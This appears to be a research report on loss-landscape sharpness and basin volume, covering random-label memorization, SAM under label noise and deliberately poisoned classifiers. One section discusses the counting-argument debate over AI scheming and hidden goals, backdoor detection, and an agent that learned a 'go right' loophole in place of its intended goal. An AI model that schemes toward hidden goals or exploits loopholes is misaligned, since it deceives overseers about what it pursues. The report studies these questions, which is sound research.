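# Whether memorizing and loophole solutions sit in sharper minima than generalizing ones

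## The claim, and how sharpness and basin volume are measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters or weights. To train one is to change those numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. An image classifier takes in a picture and puts out a probability for each possible label, and its training examples are pictures that already have labels. The training loss is the average penalty for being wrong on those examples:

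$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $f_\theta(x_i)$ for the network's output on example $i$, $y_i$ for the right answer and $\ell$ for the penalty. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small batch of examples, makes the small change to the parameters that would lower the loss on that batch fastest, and repeats with another batch.

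People already have the answers to the training examples, so a low training loss is of little use unless the network also generalizes, meaning that it performs well on examples it has never seen. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018) defines the generalization error as the difference between the training loss and the expected loss on new examples from the same distribution. Researchers estimate it with a test set kept out of training. The gap can be large. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) fitted a neural network with 269,722 parameters and a linear model with 298,369 to CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Both models classified every training image correctly, but the network got 92% of the test images right and the linear model got 49%.

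Every possible setting of that network's parameters is a point in a parameter space of 269,722 dimensions, one for each parameter. The loss landscape is the surface whose height at each point is the training loss. A minimum is a point from which no small step lowers the loss, and its basin is the surrounding region where the loss stays below a chosen cutoff. A minimum is sharp if the loss rises quickly as the parameters move away from it, and flat if the loss rises slowly. A large network has many points with near-zero training loss, and the networks at those points can behave very differently on data outside the training set.

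Some solutions are unwanted because the network may have memorized its examples one by one, or may rely on a cue or loophole that happens to score well. This report examines the hope that unwanted solutions sit in sharper, narrower minima than the intended one, and that training therefore rarely ends up in them. Even if unwanted solutions are sharper, training might still reach them, perhaps because they achieve a lower loss. It's also possible that training favours wide regions but some loophole occupies a very wide one.

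### Flat minima and large volumes

The flat minima hypothesis, that flatter minima generalize better, goes back to the 1990s. *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1994) presented an algorithm that searches for flat regions. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's fuller 1997 paper, quoted in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017), describes a flat minimum as a large connected region of parameter space where the error stays nearly constant.

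They expected such regions to generalize because of description length. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, state the principle that the best model of some data minimizes the combined length of the descriptions of the model and of its errors on the data. A flat minimum has a short description because its weights need little precision. Suppose each weight lies between −1 and 1. If any value within 0.1 of the right one will do, specifying the weight takes about 3.3 bits, compared with about 10 bits if the tolerance is 0.001. Over 269,722 weights, ignoring interactions between errors in different weights, the flat solution takes 0.9 million bits and the sharp one 2.7 million. The extra bits could store arbitrary facts about individual training examples, so on this reasoning memorization should need a sharper minimum.

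The modern interest comes largely from Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six network configurations with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. Training accuracy was about equal in most cases, but the large-batch networks did worse on test data and sat in far sharper minima. For one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 80.0% with small batches and 77.3% with large ones, and the sharpness score rose from about 29 to about 707. They attribute the difference to the noisy gradients that small batches give, which push the parameters out of narrow basins. This is a correlation across batch sizes, though, and several later groups argued that changing the learning rate can compensate for changing the batch size.

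According to the volume hypothesis, training finds solutions of a given kind roughly in proportion to the volume they occupy. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, take the name from a 2022 paper by Chiang and colleagues and separate a strong version from a more modest one. In the strong version, training draws a network at random from a Bayesian posterior, with probability proportional to $\rho(\theta)\,e^{-L(\theta)}$, where $\rho$ is the distribution of the parameters before training. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. They find the modest version reasonable, which applies only to which basin training ends in, not where it ends within that basin. In this version, the chance of ending in a given low-loss basin is proportional to how much of the starting distribution the basin covers.

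Neither hypothesis implies the other. Flat minima could generalize better even if training had no tendency to find them, and training could favor larger regions even if the largest ones held bad solutions. Experiments also show a difference between flatness and volume. In *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) compared flatness at a single point with $P(f)$, the probability that randomly initialized parameters produce the function $f$, or equivalently the total weighted volume of all parameter settings that give $f$. They estimated $P(f)$ with an approximation that treats the network as infinitely wide. Under plain SGD, both quantities tracked test accuracy, though flatness did so more loosely. When they switched to Adam, a popular variant of SGD, or to Entropy-SGD, which explicitly looks for flat regions, the link with flatness could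 break down while the link with $P(f)$ held. In another run, they kept training a network after it had reached zero training error, and its measured sharpness kept falling even though the labels it gave no longer changed.

### Measuring sharpness

Most measures of sharpness start from the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Close to a minimum, a small step $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$. The eigenvalues of $H$ are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest, $h_{\max}$, gives the worst case, in which a step of length $\epsilon$ in the steepest direction raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}h_{\max}\epsilon^2$. The trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, gives the average case. In a network with $n$ parameters, a step of length $\epsilon$ in a random direction raises the loss by $\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/2n$ on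 average.

The full Hessian of a large network is too expensive to compute, so researchers often perturb the parameters and watch the loss. They can add random noise and average the rise, or search for the worst perturbation in a small neighbourhood. Keskar and colleagues did the latter. Their score is

$$\frac{\max_{\theta' \in C_\epsilon} L(\theta') - L(\theta)}{1 + L(\theta)} \times 100,$$

where $C_\epsilon$ is a small box around the solution, a little wider for larger weights. For small boxes this again depends on the largest eigenvalue. They also noticed that their sharp minima were not sharp all round: the loss rose steeply only within a small subspace, something like 5% of the dimensions, and stayed fairly flat along most others.

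Dinh and colleagues describe a well-known defect of sharpness, which is that it can change when the network's outputs don't. In a network with rectified linear units (a common kind that passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero), multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output the same but raises the curvature in the second layer a hundredfold. One response is filter normalization, in which Huang and colleagues rescale each filter, a block of weights that work together, to length one before plotting the loss. This makes a step of a given size comparable between the original and rescaled networks. In *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Petzka, Adilova and colleagues (2019) multiply the curvature by the squared size of the weights, to similar effect. Zhang and colleagues point out that such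 layer-by-layer corrections still fail if someone rescales single neurons.

### Measuring volume

A ball of radius $r$ in $n$ dimensions has volume $\omega_n r^n$, where $\omega_n = \pi^{n/2}/\Gamma(1+n/2)$ is the volume of the ball of radius one. A basin is not a ball, so Huang and colleagues let the radius depend on direction and take an average:

$$V = \omega_n\,\mathbb{E}[r^n]$$

They pick a random direction, walk away from the minimum until the loss passes a cutoff of 0.1, record the distance $r$, and repeat for 3,000 directions.

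For basins of the same shape, volume scales as the radius raised to the number of parameters, so a small difference in radius becomes an enormous difference in volume. If one basin in the 269,722-parameter network has a radius 10% smaller than another's in every direction, the ratio of their volumes is $0.9^{269{,}722}$. Since $\log_{10} 0.9 \approx -0.0458$, the smaller basin's volume is lower by about 12,300 orders of magnitude. In two dimensions, the same 10% would reduce the area by 19%. A difference in sharpness that is barely visible on a plot can therefore, in principle, make one kind of solution practically impossible to hit by chance. Volume estimates are also fragile, because a 1% error in the radius shifts the result by nearly 1,200 orders of magnitude. If only 5% of the directions were 10% shorter, the volumes would differ by about 620 orders of magnitude instead of 12,300.

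Volume and sharpness can rank two minima in opposite ways. For example, a network with 100 parameters might have one minimum with curvature 1,000 in one direction and 1 in the other 99, and another with curvature 20 in every direction. Measured by the largest eigenvalue, the first minimum is 50 times sharper. But a basin's width in each direction is proportional to one over the square root of the curvature, and its volume is proportional to the product of these widths, so the first basin is larger by more than 60 orders of magnitude. Evidence that a solution is sharp therefore doesn't establish its volume unless it covers more than the steepest direction.

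Random sampling can also make the volume estimate far too low. Scherlis and Belrose show that although the radial formula is correct, a few thousand random directions will almost always miss the rare long ones that contribute most of the volume. They describe the resulting underestimate as "millions of orders of magnitude". To reduce it, they sample flatter directions more often, using running statistics that the Adam optimizer already keeps, and correct for the oversampling. This raises the estimates considerably, but they say it is still unclear how close the results are to the true volume.

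Their own measure, local volume, differs in two more ways. It defines a neighbourhood as the parameter settings whose predictions differ from the trained network's by less than a small threshold, whether or not the loss is low. It also measures the neighbourhood's size as its share of a probability distribution, normally the one that supplies the random starting weights. That share cannot exceed one, whereas ordinary volume is often infinite. For example, if a pixel is blank in every image, the weights attached to it can take any value without changing the predictions. Dinh and colleagues also proved that the rescaling trick gives nearly every basin infinite volume in simple rectified networks. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimate the chance of drawing a near-copy from the initialization distribution at one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. This figure covers only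 the neighbourhood of one point, whereas $P(f)$ adds up every region that yields the same function.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models whose minima are degenerate, meaning flat to second order in some directions. It describes how the basin shrinks as the cutoff does. If $V(c)$ is the volume of the region where the loss is within $c$ of the minimum, then for small $c$

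$$V(c) \sim c^{\lambda}$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. A one-parameter case, which a reply under the online essay *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* works through, shows what it adds. Let the loss be $w^{2k}$. The loss stays below $c$ as long as $|w| \le c^{1/2k}$, so $\lambda = 1/2k$. For $k=1$, an ordinary parabola, $\lambda$ is 1/2; for $k=2$ it is 1/4. At a cutoff of $10^{-8}$ the parabola's basin is 0.0002 wide and the other is 0.02 wide. For every $k$ above 1 the second derivative at the minimum is zero, so the Hessian cannot tell these cases apart and the LLC can. An ordinary bowl in $n$ dimensions has $\lambda = n/2$, and a lower value means a more degenerate minimum and, in the theory, a simpler solution. Because the LLC is only an exponent, two basins can share it and still differ in size.

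### Volume as a protection against loopholes and hidden goals

Huang and colleagues stated the argument most plainly. They argued that good minima lie in wide basins and bad ones in narrow basins, and that in high dimensions a small difference in width becomes an enormous difference in volume, so an optimizer is very unlikely to reach a bad minimum. Their evidence came from networks they had deliberately trained to be wrong on new data, and they were concerned with ordinary test accuracy.

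Belrose and Pope (2024) extended the discussion to AI safety in February 2024 with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They addressed scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. Joe Carlsmith, who had written a long report on scheming, had discussed a counting argument for expecting it. Many more hidden goals than honest ones would lead an AI to perform well in training, so other things equal, training should produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope replied with a parody. For a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 examples, roughly $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit the examples perfectly, and almost all of them are useless on other sums. By the same reasoning, the network should fail on new sums, but in practice it learns to add. They cited the deliberately spoiled networks of Huang and colleagues to show that bad solutions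 exist close to the path of training and that SGD doesn't settle on them. They put the probability that scheming would emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

That essay doesn't explain why SGD doesn't find them. One possible reason is that they occupy little volume. Scherlis and Belrose later proposed volume as an explanation for generalization, and hoped that volume estimates might one day help detect backdoors or scheming. The same reasoning would apply to loopholes if they also occupied little volume.

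Critics mostly accepted that counting functions is a mistake but denied that this settles anything. In the comments, the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth argued for counting parameter settings instead. Simple functions correspond to many more parameter settings than complicated ones, so this count correctly predicts generalization. It is less clear what it predicts about goals. One later commenter argued that a specification that leaves the goal to chance is shorter than one that spells out "helpfulness", so a preference for simplicity could favour an arbitrary goal. Another thought that simpler goals would prevail, but that the simplest one might not be the one people want.

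The dispute was still going in May 2026, when the essay *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) argued that counts of possible AIs depend on the choice of space, as in an old puzzle about random chords of a circle. The chance that a chord is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if one picks its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point on a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint. A commenter replied that friendly minds are a tiny fraction of almost any natural space. The essayist answered that few of the possible genomes for an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produced legs without difficulty.

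The parody does seem to defeat the naive count. But supporting the optimistic conclusion would require a measurement of how much parameter space the schemers or the loopholes occupy, and nobody in the exchange had one. Success at addition is weak evidence here, because "generalizes" in that case means doing well on more sums of the same kind, which is different from following the rule the designer intended. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay brought up a video-game agent that a team led by Langosco had trained to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right. It would have had a perfect record on new levels of the same sort, so no test set from that distribution could have exposed the problem. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix the behaviour. "Go right" is a simple rule, and the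 description-length argument gives no reason to expect it to sit in a sharper minimum than "get the coin". The experiments on shortcut cues later in this report address this question.

The effect of volume also depends on differences in loss. In singular learning theory, a Bayesian learner with $N$ examples gives a region with minimum loss $L_0$ a weight of roughly $e^{-N L_0} N^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the region's LLC. If the intended solution's LLC is 10 lower than a loophole's, 10,000 examples give it an advantage of $10^{40}$, but the loophole cancels this if its average loss is just 0.0092 lower. With a million examples the advantage grows to $10^{60}$, but a loss difference of only 0.00014 cancels it. SGD is not a Bayesian learner, so these figures are only a guide to the direction of the effect. Volume may determine which solution is learned when both fit the training data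 equally well. If the loophole scores better, as it can when the task is hard and the scoring is imperfect, the intended solution's extra volume matters less as more training data of the same kind is added.

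## Networks trained on random labels and mislabelled examples

The simplest way to get a memorizing solution is to train a network on random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the label of every training image with a random class. The images then had no relation to their labels, so a network could fit the training set only by memorizing it. The researchers did this with CIFAR-10 and with ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and kept the optimizer settings they had used for the true labels.

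The networks fitted the random labels anyway. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network with 1.65 million parameters, got 100% of the random CIFAR-10 training labels right but only 9.78% of the test labels, where guessing gets 10%. With true labels and no extra regularization, the same architecture got 100% on the training set and 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels, and still learned about 90% with the usual regularizers (techniques that discourage complicated fits). Training took longer than with true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The one exception was AlexNet, an older convolutional network, which failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

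They also randomized only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels until it reached 90%, the error rate of pure guessing. They proved that a two-layer network with $2N+d$ parameters can fit any labelling of $N$ examples with $d$ input numbers each. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, this is 103,072 parameters, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

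Networks of ordinary size have enough capacity to memorize their training data, so something other than limited capacity must steer training towards solutions that generalize when the labels are correct. Finding out whether that factor is geometric requires examining the minima.

### Sharpness, norms and Bayesian evidence

Krueger et al. (2017), in *Deep Nets Don't Learn via Memorization*, found that networks trained on real data ended in flatter minima than networks trained on noise, which was early evidence for the flat minima hypothesis. They took the flatness as a sign that the networks trained on real data had learned simpler functions.

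Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, looked for the same effect in a model small enough for an exact Hessian. They used logistic regression, a linear classifier, on 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones, with 784 weights and one bias. Like the deep networks, it fitted both the true labels and random ones. They then compared each fitted model with a null model that gives both classes equal probability:

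$$E = C + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \ln\frac{h_i}{\alpha} - N\ln k$$

Here $C$ is the summed training loss plus a penalty on large weights, $\alpha$ is the strength of that penalty, the $h_i$ are the curvatures at the minimum, $N$ is the number of examples and $k$ the number of classes. The middle term is a volume term, which grows as a smaller share of the plausible parameter settings fits the data. Rescaling the weights doesn't change it, because $\alpha$ has to change along with them. The last term is the null model's summed loss, $800 \ln 2 \approx 555$ here. A negative $E$ is evidence for the fitted model over guessing.

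With random labels, $E$ was positive at every penalty strength. With true labels, it fell below zero at intermediate strengths and was lowest at the strength that gave the lowest test loss. This seems to be good evidence that memorizing solutions take up less volume than generalizing ones, but $E$ was also large and positive for the true labels when the penalty was weak, even though that model classified new digits well. Its predictions were right but overconfident. Overconfidence raises the test loss, which $E$ follows more closely than it follows accuracy.

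A linear model's loss is convex, so with a weight penalty it has exactly one minimum for each set of labels. Smith and Le remark that such models have no sharp minima to avoid. The difference in $E$ therefore measures how well the labels suit the model, and can't show that training prefers one solution over another.

In deep networks the results are more mixed. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained VGG, a standard convolutional network, on subsets of CIFAR-10 with true or random labels until the training error was zero, and then computed essentially the same worst-case sharpness as Keskar and colleagues. In the larger cases the random-label networks were sharper. In the smaller cases they were *less* sharp than the networks trained on true labels. (The text speaks of smaller networks, but the caption of the plot describes one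 network on subsets of the data, so they may mean smaller training sets.)

The size of the weights more reliably separated networks trained on random labels from those trained on true labels. Neyshabur and colleagues took several norms, which measure the overall size of the weights, and divided each by the margin, which is how much the right label's score exceeds the highest wrong one. All of these ratios were higher for random labels, and the gap widened as the training set grew. One would expect this if the network has to store every random label separately, while true labels mostly repeat a pattern it already has.

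They concluded that sharpness needs a partner, and they took the form of the partnership from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the expected error of a network whose weights have random noise added. If the noise $\nu$ has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[L_{\text{new}}(\theta+\nu)] \le L(\theta) + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\nu[L(\theta+\nu)] - L(\theta)}_{\text{expected sharpness}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\frac{2N}{\delta}\right)}$$

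where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the expected loss on new data. More noise raises the sharpness term and lowers the last one. A network can have low sharpness and still get a poor guarantee if its weights are large. On this joint measure the random-label networks did come out worse: at an expected sharpness of 0.05, for instance, they had larger norms than the true-label networks.

Another of their experiments is closer to the question of loopholes. They trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images plus a set of randomly labelled images that grew from run to run. Every network had zero error on the correctly labelled images, but test error rose with the number of randomly labelled ones. The norms rose in step with test error, while sharpness alone was again a poor predictor of which networks would generalize.

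*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) describes this earlier work as mainly qualitative, and instead tests pairs of sharpness and complexity measures on the original labels. It also cites a survey by Jiang and colleagues of more than 10,000 trained models, in which two measures combining sharpness with weight norms were loosely correlated with generalization. Their rank correlations were 0.360 and 0.398, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

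### What networks learn first

The geometry at the end of training may not determine whether a network learns patterns or memorizes examples. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) studied the order in which networks learn by replacing between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones and tracking accuracy on clean validation images. Accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the network fitted the noise. The network learned the common patterns first and memorized the exceptions afterwards.

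A second experiment points the same way. They trained a network for a single pass through the data, from 100 different random starts, and recorded which examples it got right. With real data, some images were right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With noise the examples differed much less, as they should if each one has to be learned separately. Arpit and colleagues also found that some regularizers, dropout above all, slow the fitting of random labels a lot while costing little on real data. (Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training.)

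A network trained on correct labels may also memorize its training examples. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained an image network on ImageNet's ordinary labels and attached an extra output layer. They gave each image one of 100,000 random labels and trained the extra layer to predict it from the network's internal features. The random labels affected only the extra layer, so they did not train the rest of the network to store them. By the end of training, the extra layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, compared with 0.001% by chance. The same layer failed on top of an untrained network, so its accuracy came from features that the network had learned for its real task.

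Becker and colleagues then penalized the network for making the random labels predictable. On ImageNet, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each, it lowered test accuracy even when it was weak. They suggest that when a class has few examples, remembering individual examples helps the network classify similar new images. Part of the effect comes from near-copies of training images in the CIFAR-100 test set.

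This makes it hard to divide minima neatly into memorizing and generalizing ones. The ImageNet network generalizes and also stores a lot of information about individual images, and it does both at a single point in parameter space with a single sharpness. The random-label networks are an extreme case, since they store information about individual images without generalizing.

### Why random labels make a weak comparison

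Finding that every random-label network is sharper than every true-label one would not show that sharpness keeps training away from memorizing solutions, because the two kinds of network are minima of different loss functions. A network that has memorized random CIFAR-10 labels agrees with the true labels about 10% of the time, so its loss on the true labels is very high and it isn't a minimum of that loss. Training on true labels avoids that network because it fits those labels badly, regardless of how sharp it is.

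The volume hypothesis is about competing solutions on the same loss landscape. A fair test therefore needs networks that fit the same training set but differ in how well they generalize. Poisoned networks meet this requirement. Neyshabur and colleagues' experiment with 10,000 correctly labelled images partly meets it, but the networks were also trained on additional images with random labels.

Another difficulty comes from the loss itself. Classifiers normally train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the training label. For two classes, with margin $m$, this is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and its second derivative with respect to $m$ is

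$$\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

where $\sigma(m)$ is the probability given to the training label. At a margin of 2 that probability is 88% and the second derivative is 0.105. At a margin of 10 it is 0.000045. Now multiply the last layer's weights by five, which takes every margin from 2 to 10 without changing a single predicted class. The main part of the curvature along the last layer's weights drops by a factor of about 2,300. Along the earlier layers' weights the output has become five times as sensitive, which gives back a factor of 25, but the curvature still ends up about 90 times lower.

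Ordinary training makes the network more confident, unlike the rescaling trick from the previous section, which leaves the outputs unchanged. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that once the network classifies every training example correctly, cross-entropy can approach zero only if the outputs, and with them the weights, grow without limit. The final norm then mostly reflects how long training ran. A random-label network with large weights and a very low loss can therefore look flat. This may be why random labels sometimes gave less sharpness, though nobody has shown that it is.

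The step size can also determine the measured sharpness. Along a direction with curvature $h$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta h$. If $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, this factor is below $-1$, and each step overshoots by more than the last. *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2020) cites an observation by Cohen and colleagues that under gradient descent the largest curvature tends to rise until it reaches $2/\eta$, where training begins to oscillate. This limit is 200 for a step size of 0.01 and 20 for a step size of 0.1.

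That argument does not depend on the labels. Two networks trained with the same step size, one on true labels and the other on random ones, could end up near the same largest curvature, and changing the step size would change that curvature for both. The limit applies only to the direction of largest curvature, so the two basins could still differ greatly in volume.

These last two problems can hide a real difference in sharpness, so they make a null result hard to interpret but don't count against Krueger and colleagues' positive result in particular. They also make any single sharpness measurement depend on how long and how fast the network trained.

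### When only some labels are wrong

Training sets in practice contain some wrong labels among many right ones. This is a closer model of a loophole than fully random labels, because the network can either learn the general rule or fit every example.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) seems made for this case. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replaced the usual objective with the worst loss in a small neighbourhood:

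$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

Finding the true worst point would take too long, so SAM approximates it. At each step it computes the gradient on a batch of examples and moves the parameters a distance $\rho$ uphill along it. It computes a second gradient there, returns to the starting point, and takes an ordinary step using the second gradient. Each step takes about twice as much computation as a step of SGD.

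Foret and colleagues assigned random labels to part of CIFAR-10, trained a 32-layer network, and measured accuracy on a clean test set. For comparison, they included mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels and does well with noisy data.

| Share of noisy labels | SGD | Mixup | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8% | 93.0% | 95.1% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 90.0% | 93.4% |
| 60% | 48.2% | 83.8% | 90.5% |
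| 80% | 26.2% | 70.2% | 77.9% |

These are very large gains for a method that was not designed for label noise. SAM also ended in flatter regions when trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 labels. In one network, the largest curvature was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. Together, the two results suggest, but do not establish, that fitting the wrong labels requires a sharp minimum, which SAM avoids.

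The size of the loss difference should give some pause. Suppose that 20% of the labels are wrong and each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other nine classes. A network that knows the right class of every image and is honest about the noise has an average training loss of

$$-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{9} \approx 0.94$$

while a network that has memorized everything gets close to zero. In the Bayesian weighting from singular learning theory, with 50,000 examples, the rule-following region would need a local learning coefficient about 4,300 lower to make up for this. The rule and the memorized fit are not equally good minima that differ only in width. Something has to hold training back from a solution with a much lower loss, and stopping early may be enough to do it.

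*Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan, 2024) argues that SAM's gain comes from the course of training. With noisy labels, test accuracy peaks partway through training and then declines, and SAM reaches a higher peak. The loss is far from converged at that point, so the flatness of the final minimum can't be the direct cause of the gain.

Their explanation starts from the gradient of a single example. For two classes, this is the gradient of the network's output multiplied by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin and $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability the network gives to the class other than the training label. Suppose that 70 of 100 examples have correct labels and the network is fairly sure of the true classes, with a margin of 3 on the correct examples and −3 on the mislabelled ones. Then $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.047 for each correct example and 0.953 for each mislabelled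 one. These values sum to 3.3 over the 70 correct examples and 28.6 over the 30 mislabelled ones, so the mislabelled examples dominate the update. If the network were less confident, with margins of 1 and −1, the totals would be 18.8 and 21.9. Keeping the outputs small therefore lets the correct examples influence training for longer.

Baek and colleagues applied SAM's uphill move to one factor at a time to find out which matters. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels and no data augmentation, which helps to explain why their accuracies are lower than Foret and colleagues'. Peak accuracy was 52.5% with SGD and 69.5% with full SAM. Applying the move only to the first factor gave 54.1%, while applying it only to the output gradient gave 69.2%, which preserved nearly all of SAM's gain. In a simple two-layer linear network, they showed that this second version works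 approximately like a penalty on the last layer's weights and on the activations that feed into it. Adding such a penalty to plain SGD in the 18-layer network raised peak accuracy to 60.8%.

SAM helps most when it computes a separate uphill move for each training example. Computing a single move for a whole large batch is closer to the stated aim of flattening the training loss, but it gives little or no improvement over SGD. Foret and colleagues had already found that smaller groups of examples worked better. These results also count against the view that SAM helps because it ends in a flat minimum.

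Still, the penalty recovered only about half of SAM's gain. With clean labels in the same set-up, SAM beat SGD by 8 points while the penalty added about 1, so SAM must be doing something else as well. Baek and colleagues show that the label-noise results in the table above are poor evidence that memorizing solutions are sharp, but not that flatness is irrelevant to generalization in general.

Jastrzębski and colleagues also work on the course of training, but they keep curvature in the story. They penalize the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which approximates the trace of the Hessian and is cheaper to control:

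$$\mathrm{Tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\hat y}\left\|\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\hat y, f_\theta(x))\right\|^2$$

The label $\hat y$ is sampled from the network's own predictions, so the penalty does not use the training labels. Early in training those predictions are close to random, so the trace is roughly the squared gradient norm of an example with a random label. Penalizing the trace should therefore slow the learning of mislabelled examples in particular.

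They tested this on CIFAR-100 with random labels on a quarter or half of the images. For an 11-layer VGG network, the penalty raised the best test accuracy from 41.7% to 60.2% at 25% noise and from 30.1% to 51.3% at 50%. Mixup reached 52.3% and 39.2%. A deeper residual network gained less from the penalty, about 5 points in each case, and mixup did better there. For any given accuracy on the clean examples, the penalized network had fitted fewer of the noisy ones. The penalty also slowed learning of the clean examples, but by less.

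In experiments with clean labels and a small step size, the penalty lost much of its benefit unless it started early in training. Jastrzębski and colleagues also trained one network with strong regularization and another with weak regularization for 20 passes through the data, then continued training from each several times under the same weak settings. The runs that had started with a low Fisher trace ended in flatter minima and generalized better. Low early curvature, a flat final minimum and good accuracy therefore occurred together in these experiments. But if the early phase causes the other two, the flat minimum could be a by-product of learning the right things first.

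### Curvature in the inputs

Some methods look for mislabelled examples by measuring the curvature of the loss in the inputs, not in the weights as discussed so far. They keep the weights fixed, change the pixels of one image slightly, and measure how the loss on that image curves. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "truck" and sits among many correctly labelled cats, a network that has memorized it must switch from "cat" to "truck" and back within a small region of image space, so the loss should curve sharply there. Each image gets its own value, which can be used to rank images within a single network. Curvature in the weights instead describes how the average loss over all images changes as the weights change.

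In a linear classifier with output $w \cdot x$, curvature in the weights and curvature in the input can vary separately. For one image $x$ with margin $m$, the largest curvature in the weights is $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)\|x\|^2$, and the largest curvature in the input is $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)\|w\|^2$. At the same margin, a model with weights twice as large has four times the input curvature and the same weight curvature.

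Arpit and colleagues measured complexity in input space. They counted how many images have a differently classified point within a distance too small for a person to notice, and found far more such images for networks trained on noise. The count also rose steeply when a network went from learning patterns to fitting wrong labels. This is good evidence that memorization makes the boundaries between classes more intricate, but it provides little evidence about how wide the memorizing network's minimum is in parameter space.

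Sensitivity to the inputs and sensitivity to the weights are partly related. When Jastrzębski and colleagues penalized the slope of the loss with respect to the inputs, the Fisher trace also fell early in training. In a test with clean labels and a small step size, this input penalty raised an 11-layer VGG network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 36.9% to 45.3%, while the Fisher penalty raised it to 49.9%. The Fisher penalty also did much better with noisy labels.

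## Image classifiers poisoned to fail on new data

To compare good and bad solutions on one loss landscape, researchers need a network that fits the training set perfectly and still fails on new data. Ordinary training hardly ever produces one, so they have to build it. Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, believed they were the first to do so. They added an attack set, made up of images with deliberately wrong labels, and minimized

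$$L_{\text{train}}(\theta) + \gamma\, L_{\text{attack}}(\theta)$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight of the attack set. A large enough network can bring both terms close to zero. It then sits near a minimum of the ordinary training loss but may do no better than guessing on a test set. Changing $\gamma$ and the size of the attack set gave them a range of networks between good and bad.

One of their networks had only 3,781 parameters, few enough to compute the full Hessian. It was trained on the first 512 handwritten digits in MNIST, and the attack set came from the remaining training images. All the networks they compared had 100% training accuracy, but those that generalized badly had much larger leading eigenvalues. For a 32-layer network with about half a million parameters, trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, they could only estimate the overall size of the Hessian from 100 random directions,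 but the solutions that generalized badly were again sharper. They admit that this is a rough stand-in for volume, and on the small networks their eigenvalue measure could not distinguish solutions with similar test accuracy.

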